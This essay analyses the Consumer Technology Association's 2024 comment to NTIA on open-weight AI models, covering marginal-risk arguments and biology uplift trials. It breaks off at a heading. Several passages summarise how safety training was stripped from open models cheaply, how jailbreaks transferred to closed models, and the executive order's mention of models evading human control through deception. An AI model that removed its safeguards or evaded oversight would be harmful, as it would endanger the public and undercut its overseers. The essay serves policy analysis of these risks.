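# The Consumer Technology Association's 2024 comment on open AI model weights

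## The federal consultation on open model weights

In March 2024 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a US trade association, filed a comment on AI models that anyone can download with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. CTA reportedly opposed restricting these models and favored openness, with voluntary frameworks for managing risk. Four months later, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA recommended that the government leave the models unrestricted for now, monitor them, and keep the option of restricting some later.

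So the two seem to have agreed on the immediate question. Their differences are easier to follow with some background on what a model's weights are and why publishing them is a bigger step than selling access to the model.

### What happens when a developer publishes weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. The developer runs a very large number of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights, until the model behaves roughly as the developer wants. Training is the expensive part of building a model, but anyone who has the finished weights can skip it, as NTIA (2024) pointed out when it announced the consultation, and can adapt the model to new purposes with much less effort.

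A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets people use it only through a website or programming interface, as with the model behind ChatGPT. If the public can download the weights, the model is open-weight, whether or not the developer also releases the code and training data. There are many arrangements in between, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers, releasing a model in stages, or attaching conditions. Meta's terms for Llama 3, the open-weight model it released in April 2024, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license and prohibit anyone from using the model's output to improve a competing language model. NTIA observes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

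NTIA lists three consequences of making weights widely available. The first is that other people can change the model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also shrink it or merge it with other models without new data. The same techniques can remove safeguards. NTIA cites an experiment in which Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2, Meta's previous model, with 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). This cost less than $200 and didn't hurt the model's performance. NTIA also quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model for designing DNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's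 decision to leave a dangerous capability out of a model is far from final once the weights are public.

Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. They "jailbreak" the models with cleverly worded prompts, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a programming interface, which can also weaken the safeguards. But users still reach the model through the company, which can screen what they send or mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. NTIA judges that these defenses do not work reliably once the weights are released.

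The developer also loses control of the model. It can no longer see what people do with the model or cut off a user it distrusts. It can take the weights down from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, but people who already have copies can still pass them on. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so removing the weights from a site would not have stopped people from sharing them.

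Third, users can run the model on their own machines or on rented computers. This lets a hospital or a bank use the model without sending confidential records to the developer, but it also means that nobody else is in a position to notice misuse. NTIA notes, however, that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, so legal tools such as takedown requests may still have some effect on them that they lack on small models.

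A government can repeal a mistaken restriction, but it cannot restore the research and business lost while the restriction was in force. It also cannot, in practice, recall weights once they are released. Any rule that limits availability therefore has most of its effect before a model's release, when there is the least evidence about how people will use it.

### Which models the order covered

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It did not concern every downloadable model. Its subject was the "dual-use foundation model", which the order defined by several conditions that a model must meet together. Developers must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw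 data that people have not labeled). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. And it must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such dangers:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
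- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Including such models is sensible when the weights are open, because users can easily remove the safeguards.

The size condition is the weak part. To begin with, it is vague. "At least tens of billions" would ordinarily suggest twenty billion or more, but NTIA treats ten billion as the line, so the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is in or out depending on who is reading. The larger trouble is that size is a poor guide to ability, and NTIA illustrates this with two of Meta's models. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold on any reading. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion and, according to NTIA, meets the definition. Yet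 the small model beats the large one on a number of benchmarks. Meta published these scores for the versions it had tuned to follow instructions:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects, multiple choice) | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 21.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 62.2 | 25.6 |
| GSM-8K (school math problems) | 79.6 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 11.6 |

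NTIA took the comparison from a blog post, Saplin's *Llama 3 8B is better than Llama 2 70B*, which states that the smaller model won on every benchmark on Meta's model card. This is an overstatement, because the card also compares the base models (the versions before any tuning for conversation), and there Llama 3 8B trails on 10 of 11 tests. On MMLU, for example, it scores 66.6 against 69.7. NTIA's own wording, "a number of benchmarks", is still accurate. Even the base-model scores are a problem for the threshold, since a model with about a ninth of the parameters comes close on several tests. More training data probably explains much of this. Saplin gives 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for Llama 3 and 2 trillion for Llama 2.

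None of these tests measures skill at building weapons or breaking into computers, so the example shows that parameter counts are a poor guide to general ability, but danger has to be measured some other way. NTIA seems to have relied mainly on size when it included Llama 2 70B in the definition, since it found in the same report that no current model, open or closed, helped more with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the Internet already did.

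Evo is a more worrying example of this difficulty. NTIA thought it fitted most of the definition, but it has only about 7 billion parameters, and some other biological design tools have a few hundred million. Such models may be a reason to lower the threshold, but NTIA notes that if training a capable model becomes cheap enough for a very large number of people to do it, rules that cover all of them may be impossible to enforce. That would favor a narrower definition.

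### The request for comment

Section 4.6 of the order covered dual-use foundation models whose weights are widely available. Its opening sentence cited substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and then send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The Secretary was to act through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, who runs NTIA, and to consult the Secretary of State.

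NTIA works mostly on broadband access and the use of radio spectrum, but it also has the main legal responsibility for advising the President on telecommunications and information policy. Section 4.6 called only for advice, so the report could not ban a release or require a license. To impose restrictions, another part of the government would have had to act under existing law, or Congress would have had to pass a new one. The order was revoked on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the US Code reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack.

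NTIA's request for public input, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on February 26, 2024, with comments due on March 27. Among many other questions, NTIA asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and whether the definition should depend on how many entities have the weights (10,000, say, or a million). It asked how long an open-weight model usually takes to match a closed one. It also asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, other software and other sources of information. This comparison underlies the idea of marginal risk, which CTA and many other commenters took up.

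NTIA also asked about benefits to competition, research, safety and national security, whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public, and what sites that host models should do about unsafe ones. Its questions about the government's role were open-ended. Commenters could propose that the federal government set risk metrics, write standards for good practice, or support or restrict the availability of weights. NTIA invited ideas for both voluntary and mandatory schemes, so CTA was answering one of the agency's questions when it favored voluntary frameworks.

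Several business groups objected that the 30-day comment period was too short. In the *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), a letter of March 14, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Enterprise Cloud Coalition asked for at least 60 more days. CTA did not sign. NTIA evidently kept its original deadline, since Richards (2024) complained again about the short period in the Chamber's comment.

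NTIA probably refused to extend the comment period because of the order's deadline. The order allowed 270 days, ending on July 26, 2024, and 119 had passed when NTIA published the request for comment. After the comment period, NTIA had 121 days to read the responses, consult other agencies and write the report. A 60-day extension would have cut that time by about half.

NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. They came from AI developers such as Meta, Google and Stability AI, civil liberties groups, research institutes, and many trade associations besides CTA. NTIA based its report "in large part" on this feedback, along with two public events and other meetings with outside experts. The report names CTA in an endnote that quotes several commenters who made a similar point.

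Meta released Llama 3, NTIA's best illustration of the threshold problem, on April 18, three weeks after the comment deadline, so neither CTA nor anyone else who filed on time could draw on it.

### Who CTA is

CTA calls itself North America's largest technology trade association. According to George Mason University (2025), it represents more than 1,200 companies, from startups to global brands. The public knows it better for CES, the annual technology trade show it owns and produces. It also writes technical standards, including some on AI, and has an AI Working Group that helps prepare its submissions to government. CTA's *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, a two-page summary from 2024, lists eleven AI filings and statements, including an earlier comment to NTIA on holding AI developers accountable. The list covers only "several" of CTA's filings and does not include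 the comment on open weights.

Some CTA members have a direct stake in AI models. Steve Downer, whom CTA describes as an Amazon vice president, joined the association's governing Executive Board in 2021. CTA's list of the 2026 board includes the chipmaker AMD, Samsung, Sony and the software company GitLab, and it names staff of Microsoft and Google among that year's ex-officio members. The 2026 lists do not establish who was involved in 2024. NTIA names Google and Microsoft among the companies that have released open-weight models, but notes that such developers do not always release their most advanced ones. Companies like these can benefit from openness but also have interests to protect from it.

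The board members' job titles, though, suggest an emphasis on consumer products. The Amazon executive runs consumer electronics, Microsoft's representatives work on gaming, and Google's works on selling ChromeOS devices in shops. Many of the other companies on the boards make or sell televisions, audio equipment or medical devices. Firms like these would mostly build open-weight models into their products, so a restriction on releasing weights would narrow their choice of suppliers.

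## What the Consumer Technology Association argued

The full text of CTA's comment is hard to find, so this section relies on two passages that NTIA quotes in the endnotes to its report. The longer passage, from page 5 of the comment, is about the benefits of open weights. In the other, a single sentence from page 6, CTA asks NTIA to focus on marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing the weights.

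NTIA identifies the author only as "CTA". This is almost certainly the Consumer Technology Association, which uses those initials, for example in CTA (2023), a comment to NTIA on radio spectrum.

CTA does not explicitly oppose restrictions in either passage. NTIA quotes more direct comments from others. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, wrote that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions", and the data company Databricks wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level". NTIA does not cite CTA in the endnotes to its policy options, one of which was to restrict weights. CTA's opposition to restrictions is therefore an inference from its case for openness and its response to other proposals in the same months. The inference is fairly safe, but CTA may have opposed every restriction or only those the evidence did not yet support.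 Its request about marginal risk makes more sense if it opposed only the unsupported ones.

### The argument from wider scrutiny

The argument on page 5 has four steps:

1. Open-weight models have lower barriers to entry, such as cost and expertise, so more of the public can get at them.
2. A broader community of researchers and users therefore examines them and gives feedback.
3. This community helps to find and fix bugs, biases and safety problems "that may otherwise go unnoticed".
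4. AI products end up performing better and being safer.

CTA added that academics and other specialists could do more of their own research, and that groups with unusual needs and their own datasets could form around a particular platform or industry.

The association cited two works in support, though neither argues only for openness. One is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) by Seger and colleagues, whose subtitle describes it as an evaluation of risks and of "alternative methods for pursuing open-source objectives". The other is a 2024 article from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. NTIA cites the same article on a drawback of open models, which is that people may use them instead of paying for closed ones. That would leave developers with less revenue and less reason to invest in expensive research.

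Whether open weights lower the barriers to entry depends on the comparison. Using them is cheaper than training a model from scratch, which cost around $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. But someone who only wants to use a model will find it easier to visit a closed developer's website, which requires no hardware and hardly any skill. Open weights mainly let people examine and change the model itself, which can still be expensive. The Alliance for Trust in AI told NTIA that there were "significant barriers to run and modify large or advanced models", and doubted that the weights alone would tell users enough to change much. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the Alliance also argued against restricting openness in the mistaken belief that this would reduce risk. To show the gap in resources, NTIA notes that Meta expected to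 have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds.

CTA's claim about cost is most convincing for small models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that Mistral 7B could run on a laptop or even a phone. But the consultation was about dual-use foundation models, and Mistral 7B, with about 7 billion parameters, is too small to count as one.

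Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for flaws. GitHub observed that even for public content online, "the default state is obscurity", so a few famous models probably get most of the attention. Some flaws are also hard to trace from the weights alone. Hugging Face told NTIA that training data and evaluation methods also help people find biases, and that poor documentation makes the search less effective. CSET added that such documentation varies dramatically in detail.

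There is good evidence that outsiders make discoveries about models when they have enough material to study. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, quoted Carlini and colleagues, who wrote that their research on how language models memorize training text "would not have been possible" without EleutherAI's release of its GPT-Neo models and The Pile, a training dataset. This supports CTA's argument, but the researchers needed the data as well as the models. In another case, a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, which are closed. Both researchers and attackers can therefore study an open model to find weaknesses in models they cannot inspect.

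The weakest step in CTA's argument seems to be the one from finding flaws to fixing them. CTA wanted developers to draw on feedback from users as well as researchers. But Kapoor and colleagues, whom NTIA quotes, pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers have. Users also customize open models so heavily that a fix for one version may not suit another. Kapoor and colleagues thought new techniques for merging models might make up some of this loss. Publishing a fix also does not remove the old copies.

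The value of public scrutiny also depends on the type of harm. In its May 2024 response to NTIA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency treated harms that a model's deployers do not want as a separate category, such as a security hole in a system that a power company has installed. It thought that responsibly developed open models would probably be less prone to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models nobody can publicly audit. CTA's "bugs, biases, and safety issues" are mostly harms that deployers do not want, so they have good reason to install fixes. Scrutiny is much less effective against a user who wants the harmful output and can strip out the safeguards.

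Finally, researchers may be able to examine a model without its developer releasing it to everyone. NTIA's report cites this objection and CTA's argument in consecutive endnotes to the same sentence. The research organization RAND recommended "structured access", in which people use the model under conditions the developer sets, usually through a programming interface. RAND expected this to provide many of the benefits of open weights with less of the risk. Anthony Barrett, who commented separately, agreed that protected access for independent researchers could achieve the benefits of broad evaluation. He wanted developers to begin with such access and release the weights only once enough time had passed without substantial harm.

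Structured access has its own problems. IBM argued that evaluations are "severely limited in their effectiveness" without access to the weights, which an ordinary programming interface does not provide. CSET noted that many academic laboratories that build biological design tools lack the time and money to maintain an interface for others. RAND itself acknowledged that a "wider set of eyes" is more likely to catch what the original developers missed. If the developer chooses the researchers, it shuts out people it would never have thought of inviting, who may be the ones to notice what would "otherwise go unnoticed".

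For the most capable models, a generous program that let vetted researchers work with the weights could probably deliver most of the safety research CTA had in mind. It would be much less useful for the other benefit CTA described, because an industry group that wants to adapt a model to its own dataset and keep using the result needs a copy it controls.

### What CTA meant by voluntary frameworks

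CTA's support for voluntary frameworks predates the consultation. In a June 2023 letter to Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn, CTA (2023) broadly endorsed the approach of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. CTA gave a more detailed account in its *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Request for Information* (2024), which it filed on February 2, when NIST was preparing a companion guide for generative AI under the same executive order.

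CTA wanted companies to be free to use all or part of the framework, and warned NIST against creating an "explicit (or implicit) mandate" to assess risks. It also wanted guidance to address particular uses of AI rather than models in the abstract. A self-driving car is riskier than a program that makes shopping lists or suggests music, and CTA thought the precautions should reflect that.

An approach based on uses is sensible for most products, but it fits open weights badly. The developer of an open-weight model loses track of how people use it, so this approach shifts most of the responsibility to the companies that build on the model. Someone who downloads the model to write malicious software will not adopt a voluntary framework. CTA did allow for some testing of the models themselves. It told NIST that guidance on evaluating specific capabilities, "such as biological or nuclear weapons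 knowledge", would be useful.

CTA also accepted that some precautions should be standard. It believed there was a consensus that high-risk systems should undergo red-teaming before deployment, with testers acting as attackers. It wanted the testers to be qualified and independent of the product team, though they could work for the same company. It supported model cards, which are short documents describing a model's development, intended uses and shortcomings, and asked NIST to help make them more consistent. But it thought rigid checklists might do more harm than good.

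CTA's position on audits is harder to reconcile with what it told NTIA a few weeks later. It did not reject audits outright, but it said that inflexible and costly ones, including those whose results a company must publish or give to the government, could be burdensome and ineffective. It worried that competitors would exploit the results, and proposed letting businesses assess themselves and keep their answers private. Yet its case for open weights, on page 5 of the comment, depends on outsiders finding what the developer has missed. The two positions are compatible if companies should decide for themselves how much to reveal, which may well be how CTA saw it, but outsiders could then examine only the models whose developers allow it.

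CTA also wanted some requirements to be mandatory. According to its two-page summary of 2024, the national law it proposed would require developers and deployers of AI systems to adopt a governance framework with procedures to "map, measure, manage, and govern" risks. The law would also place specific obligations on those responsible for high-risk systems and override all state and local regulation of AI. Shapiro (2023), CTA's chief executive, described the proposal to the Senate in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro* and stressed that businesses could tailor their measures to the risks of their own systems. A company would therefore need a framework but would keep considerable freedom over its contents. The voluntary parts are mainly NIST's guidance and the details of compliance.

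CTA responded to a proposed compulsory scheme on April 29, 2024, about a month after the consultation on open weights closed. The Department of Commerce had proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could assist in cyberattacks. In a letter to the department, CTA (2024) asked it to narrow the identity checks and consider the reporting requirement for AI training in a separate proceeding. CTA had an interest in the proposal because many of its members provide or use cloud services.

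The letter's best argument is that a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses, but generally not what the model can do or what safeguards it has. CTA called computing capacity "only a rough approximation" of a model's size and abilities and "not a strong indicator of risk", and admitted that better benchmarks did not yet exist. The executive order's use of parameter counts raises a similar difficulty. However, CTA's evidence is poor. It cited an online glossary entry on operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, whereas the amount of computing that goes into a model depends on the total number of operations.

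CTA also predicted that reporting requirements would drive AI companies to foreign cloud providers and lead other governments to demand the same information from American firms. It questioned whether the department could get some of the customer data without a subpoena or court order. These objections would apply to many schemes for collecting information about AI development, so CTA's preference for openness did not include support for this kind of compulsory reporting.

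### CTA's later filings

After the consultation, CTA's AI advocacy extended well beyond open weights. In July 2024 it sent the Justice Department a comment on competition in AI that again promoted its national framework. In 2025 it answered three White House requests for information, on the AI Action Plan, a strategic plan for federal AI research, and, in October, regulatory reform. The first two filings were both titled *Comments of the Consumer Technology Association*.

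CTA's most visible public demand is for a single national law. In one statement, CTA complained of hundreds of state bills, and Shapiro urged Congress to pass "appropriate, effective, and preemptive national rules". CTA's web page *Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase "one nationwide rulebook" to present a 2026 update of the national framework. Such a law could protect open weights from state restrictions or impose national ones, depending on its terms, so CTA's support for preemption does not show whether it still holds its 2024 view of open weights.

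### How CTA compared with other commenters

Other business groups made similar arguments in March 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in the comment signed by Richards, also asked NTIA to focus on marginal risk, and argued that the acceptable level of risk depends on the context. The Software & Information Industry Association, which had about 375 member companies (SIIA, 2024), urged NTIA to treat openness as a gradient, with weights as one component that developers can share to varying degrees. The National Association of Manufacturers made the argument closest to the one on page 5 of CTA's comment. It valued open weights because they let independent examiners check that a model was fit for its purpose and deal with its vulnerabilities.

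The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) also thought open models were easier to understand and test, but it was more guarded about what the government should do. It asked regulators not to "put a thumb on the scale" for either open or closed models. Its main worry was that a rule without a clear distinction between dual-use models and the rest would make open development effectively impossible in the United States for all but the best-funded developers. This concern is more specific than anything in the two CTA passages, and it would matter to small firms even if regulators meant to restrict only a handful of models.

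The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, disagreed and wanted developers to keep the weights of high-risk models from wide release. It estimated from benchmark scores that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a middle position. It did not want export controls on open models yet, but thought the biological risks were serious enough for the government to prepare those controls in advance.

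A supporter of restrictions can accept CTA's whole argument from page 5, including that outside scrutiny improves models, and still think that, for a few very dangerous models, the harm from misuse would outweigh that benefit.

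## Marginal risk as the test for restrictions

On page 6 of its comment, CTA wrote that NTIA's consideration of the risks of open weights "should focus on marginal risks arising from such models". That sentence doesn't specify a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the marginal risk is large or small. For example, a new model may add a great deal to what a search engine offers but almost nothing to what models already available for download offer.

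Some other commenters were more precise than CTA about what open models should be compared with. Meta asked for a comparison with both older technologies and closed models. The Center for Democracy & Technology also wanted a comparison with smaller models, whose spread would be much harder to control. NTIA quoted 17 comments on the subject in one endnote, including CTA's, and concluded that commenters generally agreed with the marginal risk approach.

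### Where the idea comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gave the fullest account of marginal risk at the time. The position paper is dated one day after NTIA's request for comment appeared. Staff of GitHub, Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology helped write it, and all three organizations and Bommasani also filed comments. The agreement among the 17 listed commenters was therefore less independent than their number suggests. CTA's sentence is too short to show whether CTA drew on the paper.

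Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies. They adapted a method from computer security and set out six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
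3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, perhaps by using AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but they could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe.

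The framework can also count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models let people with little skill produce images of a specific person, some ran on a phone, and users could easily get around any safeguards. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models.

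Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework provides no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits and misses dangers nobody has thought of yet. It also leaves open what to do when evidence is missing, which matters a great deal for CTA's position. Having six incomplete studies out of seven is a reason to leave models alone if the government must demonstrate a marginal risk before restricting them, but a reason to wait if developers must demonstrate that there is no such risk.

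### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
- The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as smaller ones.
- The risk comes from future open-weight models, over and above the risk from weights that are already public.

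NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to policies that would restrict the availability of weights.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and is deciding whether to publish the weights. The first condition depends on how much help the novice could get if the developer kept the model closed. Publishing the weights would add little if the novice could easily jailbreak the closed model, but it could add a lot if the developer's screening would stop the novice. The second condition depends on whether textbooks, search engines and small models would be just as useful, and the third on whether the novice could already download another model that is about as good.

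The following probabilities are invented. Suppose that a determined novice would have a 5% chance of success after the release. What the release adds depends on what the novice could otherwise use:

| Alternative to the release | Chance of success | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and small models only | 1.0% | 4.0 percentage points |
| The same, plus the new model behind a well-guarded interface | 2.0% | 3.0 percentage points |
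| The same, plus comparable open-weight models already released | 4.9% | 0.1 percentage points |

The total risk is 5% in every row. NTIA requires a risk to meet all three conditions, so when comparable weights are already public, the last row applies and the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If no other developer had released such a model, the marginal risk would be 3 percentage points, although the model would be equally dangerous.

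A small increase in the probability of harm can still be unacceptable. If 100 determined novices tried every year, raising each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points would lead to one additional success every ten years on average. That might be tolerable for a crime with a few victims, but not for a pandemic.

### Objections to the test

NTIA itself raised a timing problem. Most research on what these models can do uses models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after a release that nobody can reverse. Developers can partly address this by testing a model as an attacker would before they publish it, as OpenAI did in 2025. Such tests cover only the dangers developers think to look for, and they help the government only if developers share the results. Even a good comparison made at release can become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight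 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. If such a model remains easy to jailbreak, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards further.

The test also permits many small increases in risk that add up to a large one. In the invented example, 30 releases that each added 0.1 percentage points would raise the novice's chance from 2% to 5%, though no single release would look important. A defender of the test could reply that blocking the thirtieth release would achieve almost nothing, because the novice could use one of the other 29, while everyone else would lose the benefits of the new model. That seems right about the thirtieth release, but it doesn't justify letting the total risk rise so far. A regulator could prevent this by measuring every release against the models available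 on a fixed date, or by also limiting total risk.

NTIA partly recognized this difficulty. It warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and said that the risks of both open and closed models should be managed. This is consistent with its third condition if that condition concerns what the government can usefully forbid, because a developer may be unwise to release a model even when a ban would achieve very little.

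In its comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to find state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and disrupting their operations. It could not have done this if the weights had been public. This is an argument about marginal risk under NTIA's first condition, but tests of a model's abilities do not measure this difference, so an open and a closed model could get identical scores on every test.

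The value of cutting off abusers depends on how well a company can recognize them. Kapoor and colleagues noted that defenders also legitimately search for vulnerabilities, so a closed developer must tell attackers apart from ordinary customers. Hackers who lose access can also switch to an open-weight model if a good enough one exists. OpenAI's example involved the leading models at the time, which may have had no adequate substitute.

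### Evidence against the internet baseline

In 2024, NTIA found that no current model helped more with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did, a finding that concerned its second condition. One study it cited on biological attacks was a RAND exercise by Mouton and colleagues. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise of this design, in which 15 teams used either a language model and the web or the web alone, with no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64).

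NTIA found the marginal risk for cyberattacks uncertain. Hacking tools had for years been getting easier for less capable attackers to obtain, and open models might only continue that trend. NTIA thought that in the near term, open models might add the most risk in phishing and similar deception.

The largest laboratory experiment came later. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant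 was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly reduced people's chances of success, or more than doubled them.

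The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, again with the internet alone as the baseline. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so people who learn to use them well could gain more.

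One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work requires practical skill that a chatbot cannot easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another in the trial's transcripts and notebooks, which showed that the models had often given bad advice. One task included a planning step that required no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen suitable materials, but only 29 used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Newer models no longer made several of the earlier models' mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that later trials could find more uplift, meaning extra help from AI. They did not test novices with the newer models, but their prediction makes the 2025 trial a poor basis for policy in late 2026. Jia,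 Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

### Evidence against other models

Both experiments with novices used closed models, so neither shows what publishing weights adds. The laboratory trial is still somewhat relevant to open weights because the companies' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous exchanges) were off. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models are that easy to misuse, keeping weights private prevents less harm, and the marginal risk under NTIA's first condition is smaller.

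Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with closed and open models before its release. They imitated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model until it almost never refused a dangerous request, then trained it further on biology and hacking. The resulting model was less capable overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It was roughly equal to the best existing open-weight models on biology, or slightly ahead. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

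Two choices of baseline affected these results in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get by jailbreaking. This treats the safeguards of closed models as ineffective, which makes the marginal risk of an open release look smaller. They also did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what people could already do with those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

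By November 2026 one developer, Reflection, was applying the marginal-risk test to its own release. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection rated its first open-weight model "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber risk and for loss of control. It defines a model as Limited if it does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models, which is close to NTIA's third condition.

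As part of this assessment, Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material help. The trial can't establish this, because no group worked without a model. The one high score is also a reason for caution, since a government would worry about even a rare success.

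Reflection's evidence on hacking came from 50 challenges in which Beam worked without human help. It solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and about half of the medium ones, but not the single expert one. These scores measure Beam's ability, but they are weak evidence of how much it adds for an attacker who can already use another model.

The biology tests show how far the baseline has risen. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert, Beam and the 12 other open-weight models that Reflection tested scored between 48.3% and 61%. Beam came first, but the top five were within a percentage point of each other, so its marginal contribution on this test is tiny, even though its score is almost double the 31% mark.

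*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones, but it cites Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper for this.

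## Voluntary frameworks compared with government monitoring

When NTIA wrote its report, hardly anyone had made the comparisons that a marginal-risk test requires. The agency said it could not tell whether open weights posed more marginal risks than benefits overall, so it had to recommend a policy that made sense either way.

### The three options

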